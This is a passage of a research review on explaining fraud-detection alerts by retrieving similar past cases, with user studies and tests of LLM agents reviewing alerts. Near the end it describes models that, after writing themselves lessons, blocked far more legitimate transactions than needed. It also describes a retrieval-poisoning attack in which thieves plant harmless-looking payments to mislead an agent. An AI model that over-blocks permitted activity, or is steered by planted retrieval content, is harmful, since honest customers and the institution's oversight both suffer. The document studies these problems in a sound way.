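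The subclass results matter for fraud because a model that only separates fraud from legitimate activity still processes several kinds of each. An analyst reviewing a possible account takeover would learn little from a past stolen-card case. The last hidden layer did no better than raw inputs on the subclass test, perhaps because the network has by then discarded details unnecessary for its output.

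The evidence on tabular data is limited. The two tabular data sets had only 423 and 924 training cases, and neither concerned payments. On the larger one, rankings from the last hidden layer of a trained network had a correlation of 0.62 with those from a random network, so much of the similarity that the model seemed to have learned came from the raw data.

### Should neighbours agree with the prediction?

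The identical class test suits a tool that justifies predictions. For a fraud tool, a high score is a warning sign, because a measure that passes 99.6% of the time would match almost every alert to a past fraud. If 15% of alerts are fraudulent, the nearest case would wrongly suggest fraud for nearly all of the other 85%.

Logistic regression, which works like a network with no hidden layers, shows why gradient cosine behaves this way. A case's gradient is (p − y) times its features, where p is the predicted probability of fraud and y is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. Suppose an alert has feature values 3 and 4 and a p of 0.7. Because the model predicts fraud, y is set to 1 and the gradient is (−0.9, −1.2). A past order with the same features that turned out to be legitimate has y = 0 and a gradient of (2.1, 2.8). The two gradients point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1, the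 lowest possible. A past fraud with feature values 4 and 3 has a gradient cosine of 0.96 with the alert.

Gradient cosine ranks an identical order last if it proved to be a false alarm, even though that order may be the most useful case an analyst could see. The same happens in any network that produces a single fraud score and trains with the standard two-class loss, because the outcome affects only the sign and length of the gradient. An institution could avoid this by comparing gradients of the score instead of the loss, which would give the identical false alarm a similarity of 1. The results above do not cover this version, so the institution would need to test it first.

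Hanawa and colleagues worry that people who see contradictory neighbours will start to ignore a good model, citing research on how quickly people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. This could happen in a fraud team too. But an analyst who never sees contradictory cases cannot use neighbours to find false alarms. The randomisation test and a version of the subclass test that uses types of fraud are still worth running on a fraud tool. An institution could replace the identical class test with a check of whether the neighbours' outcomes help separate true positives from false ones.

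### Is SHAP distance a reliable measurement?

SHAP distance works with any model, but it is affected by choices and errors in calculating the SHAP values. One choice is the background data, the transactions that supply values for features the calculation treats as unknown. Fraud models usually learn combinations of features, such as a high price on a new account, so changing the background can change the distances. If every feature affected the score independently, the distances would stay the same, because a new background would shift a feature's SHAP value by the same amount for every transaction. An institution should use the same background for its alerts and its case base, or some of the distance will reflect the difference between backgrounds.

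Related features can also distort SHAP values. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a 35-year-old loan applicant whose data include both age and life stage, although age determines life stage. The usual SHAP calculation fills in missing features independently, so it runs the model on impossible people, such as a 35-year-old in the life stage "older". It gave life stage a value of 0.23, the largest of any feature. When Lee and colleagues ruled out impossible combinations, that value fell to zero and age became the most important feature. Both calculations were exact, so more computing power would not have removed the difference.

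Overlapping features also distort distances, even when the calculation is otherwise sound. Suppose two transactions differ by 0.20 in the SHAP value for the account's age. If the account's opening date is added to the data and the model relies on both features equally, their SHAP values might each differ by 0.10. The distance would then drop from 0.20 to √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14, even though the model treats the transactions as it did before. Adding the SHAP values of closely related features together before calculating the distance would prevent this.

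For many models, calculating SHAP values exactly would take too long, so software estimates them from samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the estimates five times with the same model and cases, drawing 100 background cases each time. With an FT-Transformer neural network and a data set about overdue loans, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller data sets, the usual top feature came first about 96% to 97% of the time. An analyst who reopened an alert might therefore find a different main reason for the same score.

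Distances between explanations were steadier than feature rankings. A tiny change in SHAP values can make two features with nearly equal values swap ranks, but it barely affects the straight-line distance between two explanations. Almost none of the distances between runs exceeded the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly generated explanations.

But that benchmark is too loose for retrieving neighbours. By their formula, it is at least 0.12 for the loan data. Estimates from random background samples were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used all the training data as background. That is small compared with 0.12, but in a case base of a million transactions, many neighbours may differ in distance by less than 0.01, so sampling noise could determine which ten the analyst sees. Summarising the background with K-means clustering made the results vary less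 between runs, but moved the explanations further from the full-background result, to an average distance of 0.026 to 0.051.

For tree-based models, the TreeSHAP algorithm avoids this sampling noise. It calculates exact values from the branches of the trees without sampling, so it returns the same values every time for the same model, transaction and background. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose estimators even for their tree-based models so that they could treat all models alike. A bank with a random forest can use TreeSHAP, but it still has to choose a background and deal with related features.

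Estimation is also slow. One set of 9,000 loan cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds per case. At that rate, a case base of a million transactions would take 111 days, although an institution could divide the work among many machines.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Type of model | Faithfulness to the model | Cost | What an analyst learns |
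|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP distance | Any | Close neighbours have similar scores, but the reasons depend on how SHAP is calculated | Moderate for trees, high for most other models | Which features moved both scores |
| Forest proximity | Random forest, or boosted trees with weights | Reflects the branches but does not reproduce the score | Low, higher for shallow trees | How often the trees treat two cases alike |
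| RF-GAP | Random forest | Reproduces the score | Low | How much of the score rests on each case |
| TREX | Random forest or boosted trees | Explains an imitation of the model | Setup in minutes, then seconds per alert | Which cases raised or lowered the prediction |
| Hidden-layer distance | Neural network | Reflects the network's processing but may miss subtypes | Low | That the network processed two cases alike |
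| Gradient cosine | Neural network | Depends on the model, but favours the predicted class | High for large networks | Little without technical training |

The storage needed for gradient cosine grows with the size of the network, because each gradient has as many numbers as the network has parameters. The largest network that Hanawa and colleagues tested had 2.2 million parameters. Storing its gradients for a million cases would take about 8.8 terabytes at four bytes per number, while storing a last hidden layer of 100 numbers for each case would take 0.4 gigabytes. The networks in the tabular tests had about a thousand parameters, so storage would be less of a concern for them.

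For a random forest, RF-GAP is the best choice for showing what a score is based on, though analysts would still need the cases' data and SHAP values alongside the weights. For a neural network, hidden-layer distance seems a safer starting point than gradient cosine, despite its lower test results. It takes little compute, and it doesn't use a past case's outcome to judge its similarity, so false alarms can appear among the neighbours.

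## Do people judge predictions better when they see similar cases?

Researchers seem to have shown similar past cases to working fraud analysts in only one published study. In 2019, four analysts at Rabobank individually tried the dashboard that Weerts and colleagues had built, while thinking aloud. They then filled in a standard questionnaire about how useful and easy to use it seemed, rating its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average. The researchers label a second average, 5.96, "perceived utility", but it is presumably the rating for ease of use, which the questionnaire also covers.

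Four analysts are too few to establish much. If the reported standard deviation of 1.2 describes the spread between analysts, the 95% confidence interval for usefulness runs from about 3.7 to the top of the scale. The analysts also had no other version of the dashboard to compare it with, such as one without the neighbour plot. Most importantly, Weerts and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Attributions made the online merchant's analysts more confident without improving their decisions, so analysts could also rate neighbours highly without deciding any better.

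The analysts' comments are more informative. The plot visualized hunches they already had about which detection rules to trust. Weerts and colleagues therefore expect it to help most with alerts where an analyst has no strong hunch yet. Such alerts should keep appearing, because banks constantly retrain their models and the reasons for alerts change. This is plausible, but the evidence on whether seeing similar cases improves decisions comes from studies of different tasks with different participants.

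### Neighbours compared with attributions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of explanation on 26 people, most of them highly educated and experienced with machine learning. Half guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had.

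Participants first judged 16 cases on their own. They then saw the same cases in a new order with a random forest's predictions. Eight came with LIME attributions and eight with the two nearest neighbours from the training data. For each neighbour, the screen showed the model's prediction and the true answer. The tool chose neighbours by comparing feature values (for biographies, the words they contained), not how the model had processed each case.

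The researchers picked cases so that the model was right about only ten of the 16, or 62.5%. Participants who copied the true answer of the nearest neighbour would have been right 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for biographies. To do better, they had to think about how the neighbours compared with the case.

| | Accuracy on incomes | Accuracy on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
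| With prediction and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With prediction and two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

When participants saw neighbours, they did better than they or the model did alone. The improvement over their unaided answers was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and borderline for incomes (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

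The difference between the explanations came from the cases where the model was wrong. When the model was right, participants made 114 correct decisions out of 130 with each explanation. When it was wrong, they made 16 correct decisions out of 78 with LIME and 34 out of 78 with neighbours. Working alone, they had been right about 31 of those LIME cases and 38 of those neighbour cases. LIME therefore led to a lot of overreliance, while neighbours led to little.

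The study can't show that neighbours are better than a prediction alone, because no participant saw predictions without an explanation. The model also failed more often in the study than on ordinary test data, where it was correct on 80.8% of incomes and 75.4% of biographies. If participants had behaved the same way at those rates, their accuracy would have been 80.7% and 75.8% with neighbours, and about 73% on both tasks with LIME. Neighbours would still have helped more than attributions, but participants who saw them would have been only about as accurate as the model.

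### How neighbours exposed the model's mistakes

Participants paid close attention to whether the model had been right about the neighbours. Adding up the counts for both tasks gives:

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions | Model right about the case | Participants right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 126 | 93 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 59 | 37 | 5 of 22 |
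| Both wrong | 23 | 0 | 20 of 23 |

Whenever the model was wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the case, and participants nearly always overruled it. They made 20 correct decisions this way, and in seven of them they also changed a wrong answer they had given earlier. It helped participants much less when the model was wrong about only one neighbour.

Participants also checked whether the neighbours resembled the case. One rejected a neighbour because the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could matter at that person's age. A neighbour that looks dissimilar gives less reason to believe the model. Others learned from the neighbours what to look for. One participant overruled the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues and that both neighbours, who were professors, had biographies that did too. The closest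 thing to a warning in the LIME display was a set of features that counted about equally for and against the prediction, and few participants noticed it.

Two neighbours that the model got wrong would be a much weaker warning in fraud review than in income prediction. A model that is right about 80.8% of incomes would be wrong about both of two randomly chosen people only about 4% of the time, so two errors stand out. But 85% of the online merchant's reviewed orders were legitimate, so two randomly chosen orders from that queue would both be false alarms 72% of the time. An analyst would need many more neighbours to see that unusually many of the cases similar to an alert were false alarms. This fits the finding from simulated users that about 20 neighbours were necessary on the bank's data.

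Chen and colleagues expect neighbours to be especially useful to people who know little about a task, since it takes no expertise to notice that the model got similar cases wrong. The five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours, but people selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway.

Participants often misjudged what had helped them. Eleven preferred attributions, ten preferred neighbours and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred attributions, seven had made better decisions with neighbours.

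### A larger study that favoured attributions

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) ran much larger experiments and reached a different conclusion. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. For each of 32 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Some saw the prediction alone, and others also saw one of four types of explanation: the overall importance of each feature, feature attributions for the case, nearest neighbours, or counterfactuals.

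*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. For predictions about reoffending, the more familiar subject, attributions met more of these criteria than the other explanations did. For predictions about trees, many of the explanations met none of them. A follow-up with three experiments, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that attributions kept their advantage on familiar tasks even when the model was complex.

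Chen and colleagues think the choice of neighbours explains the disagreement. They say Wang and Yin showed only neighbours that the model had classified correctly, always one from each predicted class. Participants could therefore never see the model fail on a similar case. In fraud review, showing only correctly classified neighbours would remove every false alarm from the display.

This explanation fits the counts above, but Chen and colleagues proposed it after the study and did not test it. The two studies differed in their tasks and measures. A proper test would randomly assign people to see neighbours with or without the model's mistakes. Until someone runs that test, an institution would be wise to keep those mistakes visible, because hiding them removes the evidence that participants in the smaller study used most successfully.

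Neighbours can also help people spot a wrong prediction when they look unlike the case being judged. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to represent a class well. Non-experts rated the correctness of the model's wrong predictions at 2.49 on average with representative neighbours and 2.83 with ordinary ones. They rated correct predictions at about 4.3 with both kinds. When the model has picked the wrong class, good examples of that class presumably make the mismatch easier to see.

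In studies with pictures, which people can compare at a glance, showing similar examples (nearest neighbours) has tended to help more than other explanations. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) tested three kinds of explanation on people deciding whether to trust an AI system that identified mushrooms. Nearest neighbours improved decisions more than heat maps of the important parts of the picture or lists of the concepts the system had detected, although the effects varied from one mushroom to another. *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* also found, with 320 lay people and 11 experts, that neighbours helped people classify images more than feature attributions did.

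On the other hand, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that examples often persuaded non-experts to follow predictions even when the predictions were wrong. Haag's pooled estimate, which showed almost no average benefit from examples over predictions alone, may therefore combine results from displays that help people notice errors and displays that hide them.

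### When the model's neighbours look wrong to people

In the butterfly experiment, an accurate classifier chose neighbours that misled people because they didn't look alike. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with chest X-rays. Crowdworkers without medical training saw an X-ray next to its nearest healthy neighbour and its nearest neighbour with pneumonia, and had to decide whether the first X-ray showed pneumonia. The classifier that chose the neighbours was 97.3% accurate, but the crowdworkers were right only 63.8% of the time, about the same as the 65.9% they achieved with a random example of each class.

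Liu and colleagues then trained a model on human judgments of similarity as well as on diagnoses. They showed 100 crowdworkers sets of three X-rays and asked which of two looked more like the third, called the reference. This produced 2,000 judgments. For each one, the training calculates a penalty from the distances d inside the model:

penalty = max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0).

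If the chosen X-ray is at a distance of 2.0 from the reference and the rejected one is at 2.4, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero when the rejected X-ray is at least 1 farther from the reference than the chosen one. Training weights this penalty equally with the usual penalty for wrong classifications, so the model learns both to separate the classes and to match people's judgments of similarity.

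With neighbours from this model, crowdworkers were right 79.1% of the time, 15.3 percentage points more than with neighbours from the ordinary classifier. Closer resemblance may not explain the whole gain. When other crowdworkers compared the two models' nearest neighbours from the predicted class, they preferred the new model's neighbour only 51.6% of the time, which could easily be chance.

A bank could collect the same kind of judgments from its analysts. For the $900 camera bought from a two-day-old account, the tool might show a $950 camera bought from a one-day-old account and an $880 phone bought from a three-year-old account, and the analyst would pick the more similar purchase. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 judgments would take about 17 hours. But Liu and colleagues tested only images, and people can't take in a transaction at a glance as they can an image. Two analysts might also disagree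 about what makes orders alike much more often than two people would disagree about butterflies.

### Similarity to the model or to the analyst

A retrieval tool can select neighbours by SHAP distance or by how similar they look to the analyst. Neighbours close by SHAP distance were scored for similar reasons, but if they look unrelated to the alert, the analyst can't easily tell whether the comparison makes sense or apply what they know about such purchases. Neighbours that look similar are easier to compare, but the model may have scored them for different reasons.

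Human judgments of similarity can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated this with two fictional insect species that differed in head and body size. Tail length and texture were unrelated to species. The researchers tested three ways of choosing neighbours for simulated people, who assigned each insect the species of the neighbour they judged most similar to it.

| Source of the neighbours | Accuracy if people notice only tail and texture | Accuracy if people weigh all four features equally |
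|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on species | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Model trained only on human similarity | 56.8% | 100% |
| Model trained on both | 75.9% | 100% |

Learning from people's judgments helped models a great deal when the people paid attention to relevant features. When they paid attention only to irrelevant ones, a model that copied their judgments did little better than guessing, and adding their judgments to the species labels made almost no difference.

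Fraud analysts know far more about their subject than the first simulated group did, but they face opponents who try to fool them. A careful thief imitates an honest customer, so a tool based on analysts' sense of similarity might show the thief's order alongside honest purchases. A model that combines over a hundred features might detect a pattern that analysts overlook. Training on similarity both as analysts judge it and as the model computes it therefore seems more promising, though nobody appears to have tried it on payments.

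Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on human judgments may also learn the biases of the people who supplied them. If a bank's analysts tend to see customers from one neighbourhood as alike, the tool could start retrieving those customers as similar cases for one another.

### Persuading instead of justifying

Liu and colleagues object to leaving a fraud model unchanged and adding a second model to find convincing lookalikes for each alert, because such examples would persuade people instead of justifying the prediction. The fraud model doesn't use the second model's measure of similarity to score orders, so a close resemblance doesn't explain why it flagged one. An analyst who took the lookalike as the reason for the alert would be mistaken, even if the alert was correct.

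The one-sided display described earlier, which makes the model's answer look like the closer match, also steered people toward that answer in the X-ray experiment. Their accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.0% with distances from the ordinary classifier, and from 79.1% to 90.0% with distances from the model trained on human judgments.

The same display would do harm with fraud alerts, most of which are false alarms. The better the tool was at finding past frauds that resembled an alert, the more honest customers analysts would probably turn away.

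### Explaining the differences between cases

Another way to reconcile the two kinds of similarity is to retrieve cases that people can recognise as similar and then show how the model treats the remaining differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from property valuation, where a valuer starts with the price of a similar house and adjusts it for differences in size, condition and location. The paper's tool adjusts a past case one feature at a time until it matches the new one, and records how the model's prediction changes at each step.

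They developed the method for predicting amounts but suggest that it could also work with a classifier's probabilities. Suppose a past order for a $600 camera from a nine-day-old account scored 430, and today's order scores 560. The tool raises the past order's price to $900, which brings the score to 500, and then makes the account two days old, which brings it to 560. The analyst can see how much each difference affects the score. If changing the delivery time by one minute had added 100 points, the analyst would have reason to question the score, because the model would be scoring two nearly identical orders very differently.

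Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people who estimated house prices or salaries. People made smaller errors when the past cases came with stepwise adjustments than when they came with none. Two simpler aids, a regression line through the past cases and a single straight-line adjustment for each case, did not clearly reduce errors. Errors fell when people saw two past cases instead of one, and rose when they saw four instead of three.

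The simulated fraud analysts needed 20 or so neighbours, which seems to conflict with that result, but they only had to combine outcomes and distances. The people estimating prices had to compare every feature in a table. A fraud tool could plot many neighbours to show the proportion of frauds, and the analyst could open only two or three in detail.

In interviews, five property professionals liked changing one feature at a time because it matched how they already worked. One objected that the intermediate houses never sold, so they have no real prices, and basing further adjustments on them could add uncertainty. Another saw a very large adjustment as a sign that the two houses were too different to compare. A fraud analyst could likewise judge a past order too different from the alert if its score needs a very large adjustment to match the alert's.

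### Evidence from radiologists

Showing people similar cases has been tested more thoroughly in radiology than in fraud analysis. Radiology tools search an archive for past scans that resemble the current one and show their diagnoses. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, readers correctly identified 55.88% of growths in and around the eye using their normal reference sources, and did significantly better with the retrieval tool. They worked faster when they used only the tool, but more slowly when they used it alongside their normal sources.

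Results for lung disease are similar but less certain. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, trainees' accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, but this could be chance (p = 0.302). The same paper cites two earlier studies of similar software. In the study by Pogarell and colleagues, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.3% among trainee radiologists and from 30% to 85.3% among students. In the study by Haubold and colleagues, it rose from 18.4% to 33.6% among trainees, but they had no reference material in the first round, so the comparison probably overstates how much the software would help in normal work.

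These radiologists also had to name one of many possible diseases rather than check a model's prediction, and a retrieved scan could suggest a disease they hadn't considered. *Mind the gap*, a review of such tools, lists help with rare or complex conditions among their main uses. Similar cases might help a fraud analyst recognise an unfamiliar scheme in the same way, but the radiology results give less reason to expect better decisions on routine false alarms.

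## What happens when a language model reads the similar cases?

A language model can now do part of the review before an analyst opens an alert. It works as an agent, which means it can call tools, such as a search of an account's transactions, and then write a recommendation with reasons. Some of these agents also look up similar past cases. The analyst then starts from the model's interpretation of those cases, which can be wrong even when every fact in it is correct.

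### Sixty uncertain payments

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested such an agent on PaySim, a public data set of 6.4 million simulated mobile-money payments, 0.13% of them fraudulent. Before a boosted-tree model scored the payments, Sharma removed the sender's balances from the data, because a quirk in the simulator meant a model could have found nearly all the fraud from them alone. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount for 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments.

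The agent, Llama 3.3 70B, reviewed 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. One tool gave it the payment's details, and another the score and the five largest SHAP values. A third described the accounts' links, such as how many different senders had paid the recipient. The fourth returned the distances to the two nearest frauds and the two nearest legitimate payments in the training data, searching each class separately so that the far more numerous legitimate payments would not fill the results. This tool showed the agent only the four distances, not the past payments themselves.

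Sharma told the agent to treat the score as the strongest single piece of evidence, answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and explain why. The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases (65%). A rule that called a payment fraudulent whenever its score was at least 0.5 was right in 43 (72%).

The agent and the threshold disagreed about eight payments. In all eight, the score was above 0.5, but the agent answered "not fraud" and pointed out that the nearest legitimate case was closer than the nearest fraud. Six were frauds, so the agent turned six correct decisions into mistakes and corrected only two. The agent did not clearly improve on the score, though eight disagreements are too few to prove that it was worse, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

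The harm from such mistakes depends on the fraud rate. Of the 30 frauds, the agent missed six that the threshold would have caught, and of the 30 legitimate payments, it cleared two that the threshold would have flagged. In the online merchant's queue, where 15% of orders are fraudulent, those rates would mean three more missed frauds and about six fewer wrongly declined orders per hundred. The agent would then be more accurate than the threshold but would cost the merchant more money. If all orders had the same price, the additional missed frauds would cost nine times that price, and the additional accepted orders would save about 4.5 times that price.

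### A fraud that looked legitimate

One of the payments was a cash-out (a withdrawal) of 411,566.70, larger than about 94% of cash-outs in the data. The receiving account had started with a zero balance and had received money from nine senders. The score was 0.677, and the two largest SHAP values pointed towards fraud.

The agent wrote that the score was "the strongest piece of evidence" and that the nine senders could be suspicious. It still classified the fraudulent payment as legitimate, because the nearest legitimate case was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraud was at 0.072.

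The tool used plain feature distance, which ignores how the model scored the two payments. It measured each feature in standard deviations, so both past payments appeared almost identical to the new one. One was legitimate and the other fraudulent, which was a reason for doubt, but the agent treated the small gap between them as decisive.

The gap the agent relied on may not have meant anything because, as with the trust score, the larger class tends to supply the closer match. PaySim has about 550 legitimate cash-outs for every fraudulent one. Among cash-outs, only four of the model's basic inputs vary freely: the time, the amount, and the recipient's balance before and after. If frauds and legitimate cash-outs were distributed the same way across those four inputs, the nearest legitimate one would typically be about 4.8 times closer (the fourth root of 550). In this case it was 5.1 times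 closer, which is roughly what one would expect if the distances carried no information about fraud. This calculation assumes that the tool kept the class proportions of the full data, because Sharma doesn't report how many cases it searched in each class.

### What could explain the failure

The agent retrieved all four kinds of evidence in all 60 cases, so the problem was not that it overlooked the score. Telling it to give the score the most weight was not enough to fix the problem.

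Several other explanations are possible. The distances may have been misleading because they didn't take the model into account, or because the numbers of cases were unequal. The agent may have needed to see the past payments to judge whether the comparison made sense. Llama may also be poor at weighing conflicting numbers. Sharma ran one model once, with one prompt and one way of retrieving cases, so the results can't separate these explanations. Llama 3.3 is also an open model from 2024, and newer models might handle the same evidence differently.

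The distances may not have caused the wrong verdicts, because a language model's stated reason may differ from what determined its answer. Running the eight cases again without the distance tool would have tested this directly.

Sharma suggests that the agent was unlikely to beat the classifier by much because all its tools drew on the same classifier and features. This is mostly right, but the account links were new information because the version of the classifier used here did not include them. The agent noticed the nine senders in the cash-out case but dismissed them.

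The agent never chose to escalate a case, so Sharma afterwards devised a rule that sends a payment to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two payments, including the cash-out, and the agent had been wrong about both. Of the other 58, the agent got 39 right, while the threshold would have got 41. The rule left four of the six harmful changes in place, even on the cases Sharma used to design it. Sending all eight disagreements to a person would have caught all six.

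### Letting the model read whole cases

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, gave language models the past transactions themselves. Their tool keeps the ten features that are most important in a random forest. It looks for past transactions that match the new one on as many categories, such as card type, as possible, then ranks them by how close their numerical values are to the new one's. The language model reads the 20 closest, each written out as text with its outcome, and rates the new transaction's risk from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as fraud.

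Without past cases, the models were almost useless. With them, they improved greatly, as these F1 scores show for IEEE-CIS, a data set of real transactions, and for PaySim:

| Model | IEEE-CIS, no cases | IEEE-CIS, 20 cases | PaySim, no cases | PaySim, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

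TabM, a neural network trained directly on the transactions, scored 0.82 on IEEE-CIS and 0.92 on PaySim. The PaySim results deserve less weight because the researchers kept the sender's balances, whereas Sharma removed them.

Much of the improvement may have come from copying the outcomes of the retrieved cases. The PaySim test contained only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the retrieved cases were frauds, and for the other two, all were legitimate. Every language model with access to past cases caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), which Tan and colleagues attribute to the models often following the majority. A simple majority vote among the retrieved cases would have caught the same 11 and missed the same two.

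The Gemma models relied especially on the share of frauds among the neighbours. Qwen and GPT-OSS also used differences between the new transaction and the old ones, but this did not always help. On PaySim, only 15% of the transactions that GPT-OSS-120B flagged were fraudulent, compared with 65% for Gemma 3-27B. The researchers think the reasoning models sometimes gave too much weight to harmless differences. On IEEE-CIS, where neighbours more often had mixed outcomes, Gemma lost its advantage.

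The published comparison doesn't include a simple neighbour count, so it can't show how much the language models added by reading the cases. The experiment also didn't give the models a fraud classifier's score, so it doesn't test whether past cases would help them correct one.

One example shows how easily a written explanation can support either answer. Without past cases, GPT-OSS-20B rated a fraudulent $12 credit-card purchase at 2. Its explanation was that small amounts are typical of legitimate purchases and that the buyer's email address was with Gmail, a reputable provider. With past cases, it rated the purchase at 4 and listed the small amount and the Gmail address among the warning signs. Both explanations sound sensible, but the second is more useful to an analyst because it names five past cases that supposedly show the pattern, which the analyst can open and check.

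### Past cases as cited evidence

Torres and colleagues describe an anti-money-laundering system that builds in such checks. For each alert, it assembles a small set of evidence: bank policy, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the transactions, and similar past cases with notes. Every item has an identifier that the language model must cite.

The search first filters the evidence by customer, time period, type of alert, region, product and access rights, then ranks what remains by relevance. Fixed quotas prevent any one kind of evidence from filling the bundle. The tool also removes near-duplicates and prioritizes the latest version of a policy. Only cases from the training period can appear as past cases, so the model can't retrieve the outcomes of the test alerts.

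The language model recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating. It has to list the evidence for its recommendation separately from the evidence against it and any missing evidence. A program then checks that the cited items exist and that the model's amounts and dates match them. If either check fails, the model has to try again.

Two further checks test whether the language model's stated reasons affect its recommendation. The first makes a small change to the facts, such as removing a link to a risky account, to see whether the decision changes. A separate set of rules or a simple scoring model is used to determine whether it should. The second removes an important piece of evidence the model cited and runs the model again. If the model still relies on the missing item, its explanation was not faithful.

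Torres and colleagues report these results on synthetic alerts:

| | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and both further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of escalations | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Share of suspicious alerts escalated | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Citations that exist | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
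| Appropriate response to removed evidence | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The best conventional model, a neural network that analyses links between accounts, had a precision of 0.46 and caught 71% of suspicious alerts. The full system did slightly better on both, but Torres and colleagues give no margins of error and do not name the language models they used.

These figures also don't show how much the past cases helped, because the system retrieved them together with policies, customer profiles and transactions. Testing the system without past cases would have measured their effect. The notes were artificial too, and real investigators' notes would be less consistent. For one data set, software wrote the notes from the transaction data, and for the other it could use the simulator's labels for the laundering schemes. No experienced investigator reviewed the system's explanations.

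Even in the full system, 98% of the citations existed but only 53% of the escalated alerts were suspicious, so nearly half of the escalations came with a well-documented case against an innocent customer. Checking citations and numbers would not have caught the cash-out mistake either, because the agent reported both distances correctly. The removal test might have confirmed that the distances determined the decision, but not that they were a bad reason to clear the payment.

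Criminals can also manipulate the past cases a model reads. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, a survey of language models in fraud work, Gabani (2026) warns that attackers can plant misleading material where a model will retrieve it. For example, a thief might make a few harmless payments that closely resemble a planned theft. This would be especially likely to fool an agent that clears a payment because of one very similar legitimate case.

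### Newer models

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on 16,140 real transactions from a payment company. Its system reads up to 15 of the customer's own earlier transactions instead of similar cases from other customers. For customers with at least three earlier transactions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 1.9% of new transactions when given no history, 4.5% when given the customer's own history, and 60.6% when given the history of another customer chosen at random. Badly matched cases might have a similarly large effect in a tool that retrieves similar cases.

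The same researchers had models write themselves weekly lessons from past mistakes. These lessons made the models block far too many transactions. In a sample with 5% fraud, the share they blocked rose from 6% to 15% for Sonnet 4.6, from 5% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 9% to 41% for GPT-5.4. When a program tested each proposed rule against known outcomes before adopting it, Sonnet 4.6 still blocked about 6% of transactions but caught more of the fraud. Later releases of these models did worse on the same data, so replacing Llama with a newer model might not fix the problem that Sharma found.

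Tests from November 2026 cover other tasks. *AMLBench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on tracing stolen funds in 24 blockchain cases, and *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tests three open models on applying a written policy to possible sanctions-list matches. There is also little evidence about the people who would use such recommendations. Of the 18 studies of fraud and investigation that Gabani reviewed, only three included any human or user-facing evaluation. Neither Sharma nor Torres and colleagues tested whether analysts would notice when an agent's explanation was wrong.

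## Which past cases should the tool draw on?

A payment recorded as "legitimate" in the case base may be one that the customer confirmed by phone, one that an analyst approved on instinct, or one that nobody has complained about yet. A person or a language model comparing an alert with similar cases usually takes the recorded outcomes as fact. The institution also decides how many old cases to keep and in what proportions, which can change the share of frauds among the cases similar to an alert even when every recorded outcome is correct.

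### What the recorded outcomes mean

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how a European card-payment system labels payments. Investigators phone cardholders about the riskiest payments and record each one as genuine or fraudulent. Other cardholders later dispute payments that nobody had checked. After a set period, such as a month, the system records everything else as genuine by default. Most of the "legitimate" cases are therefore payments that nobody disputed.

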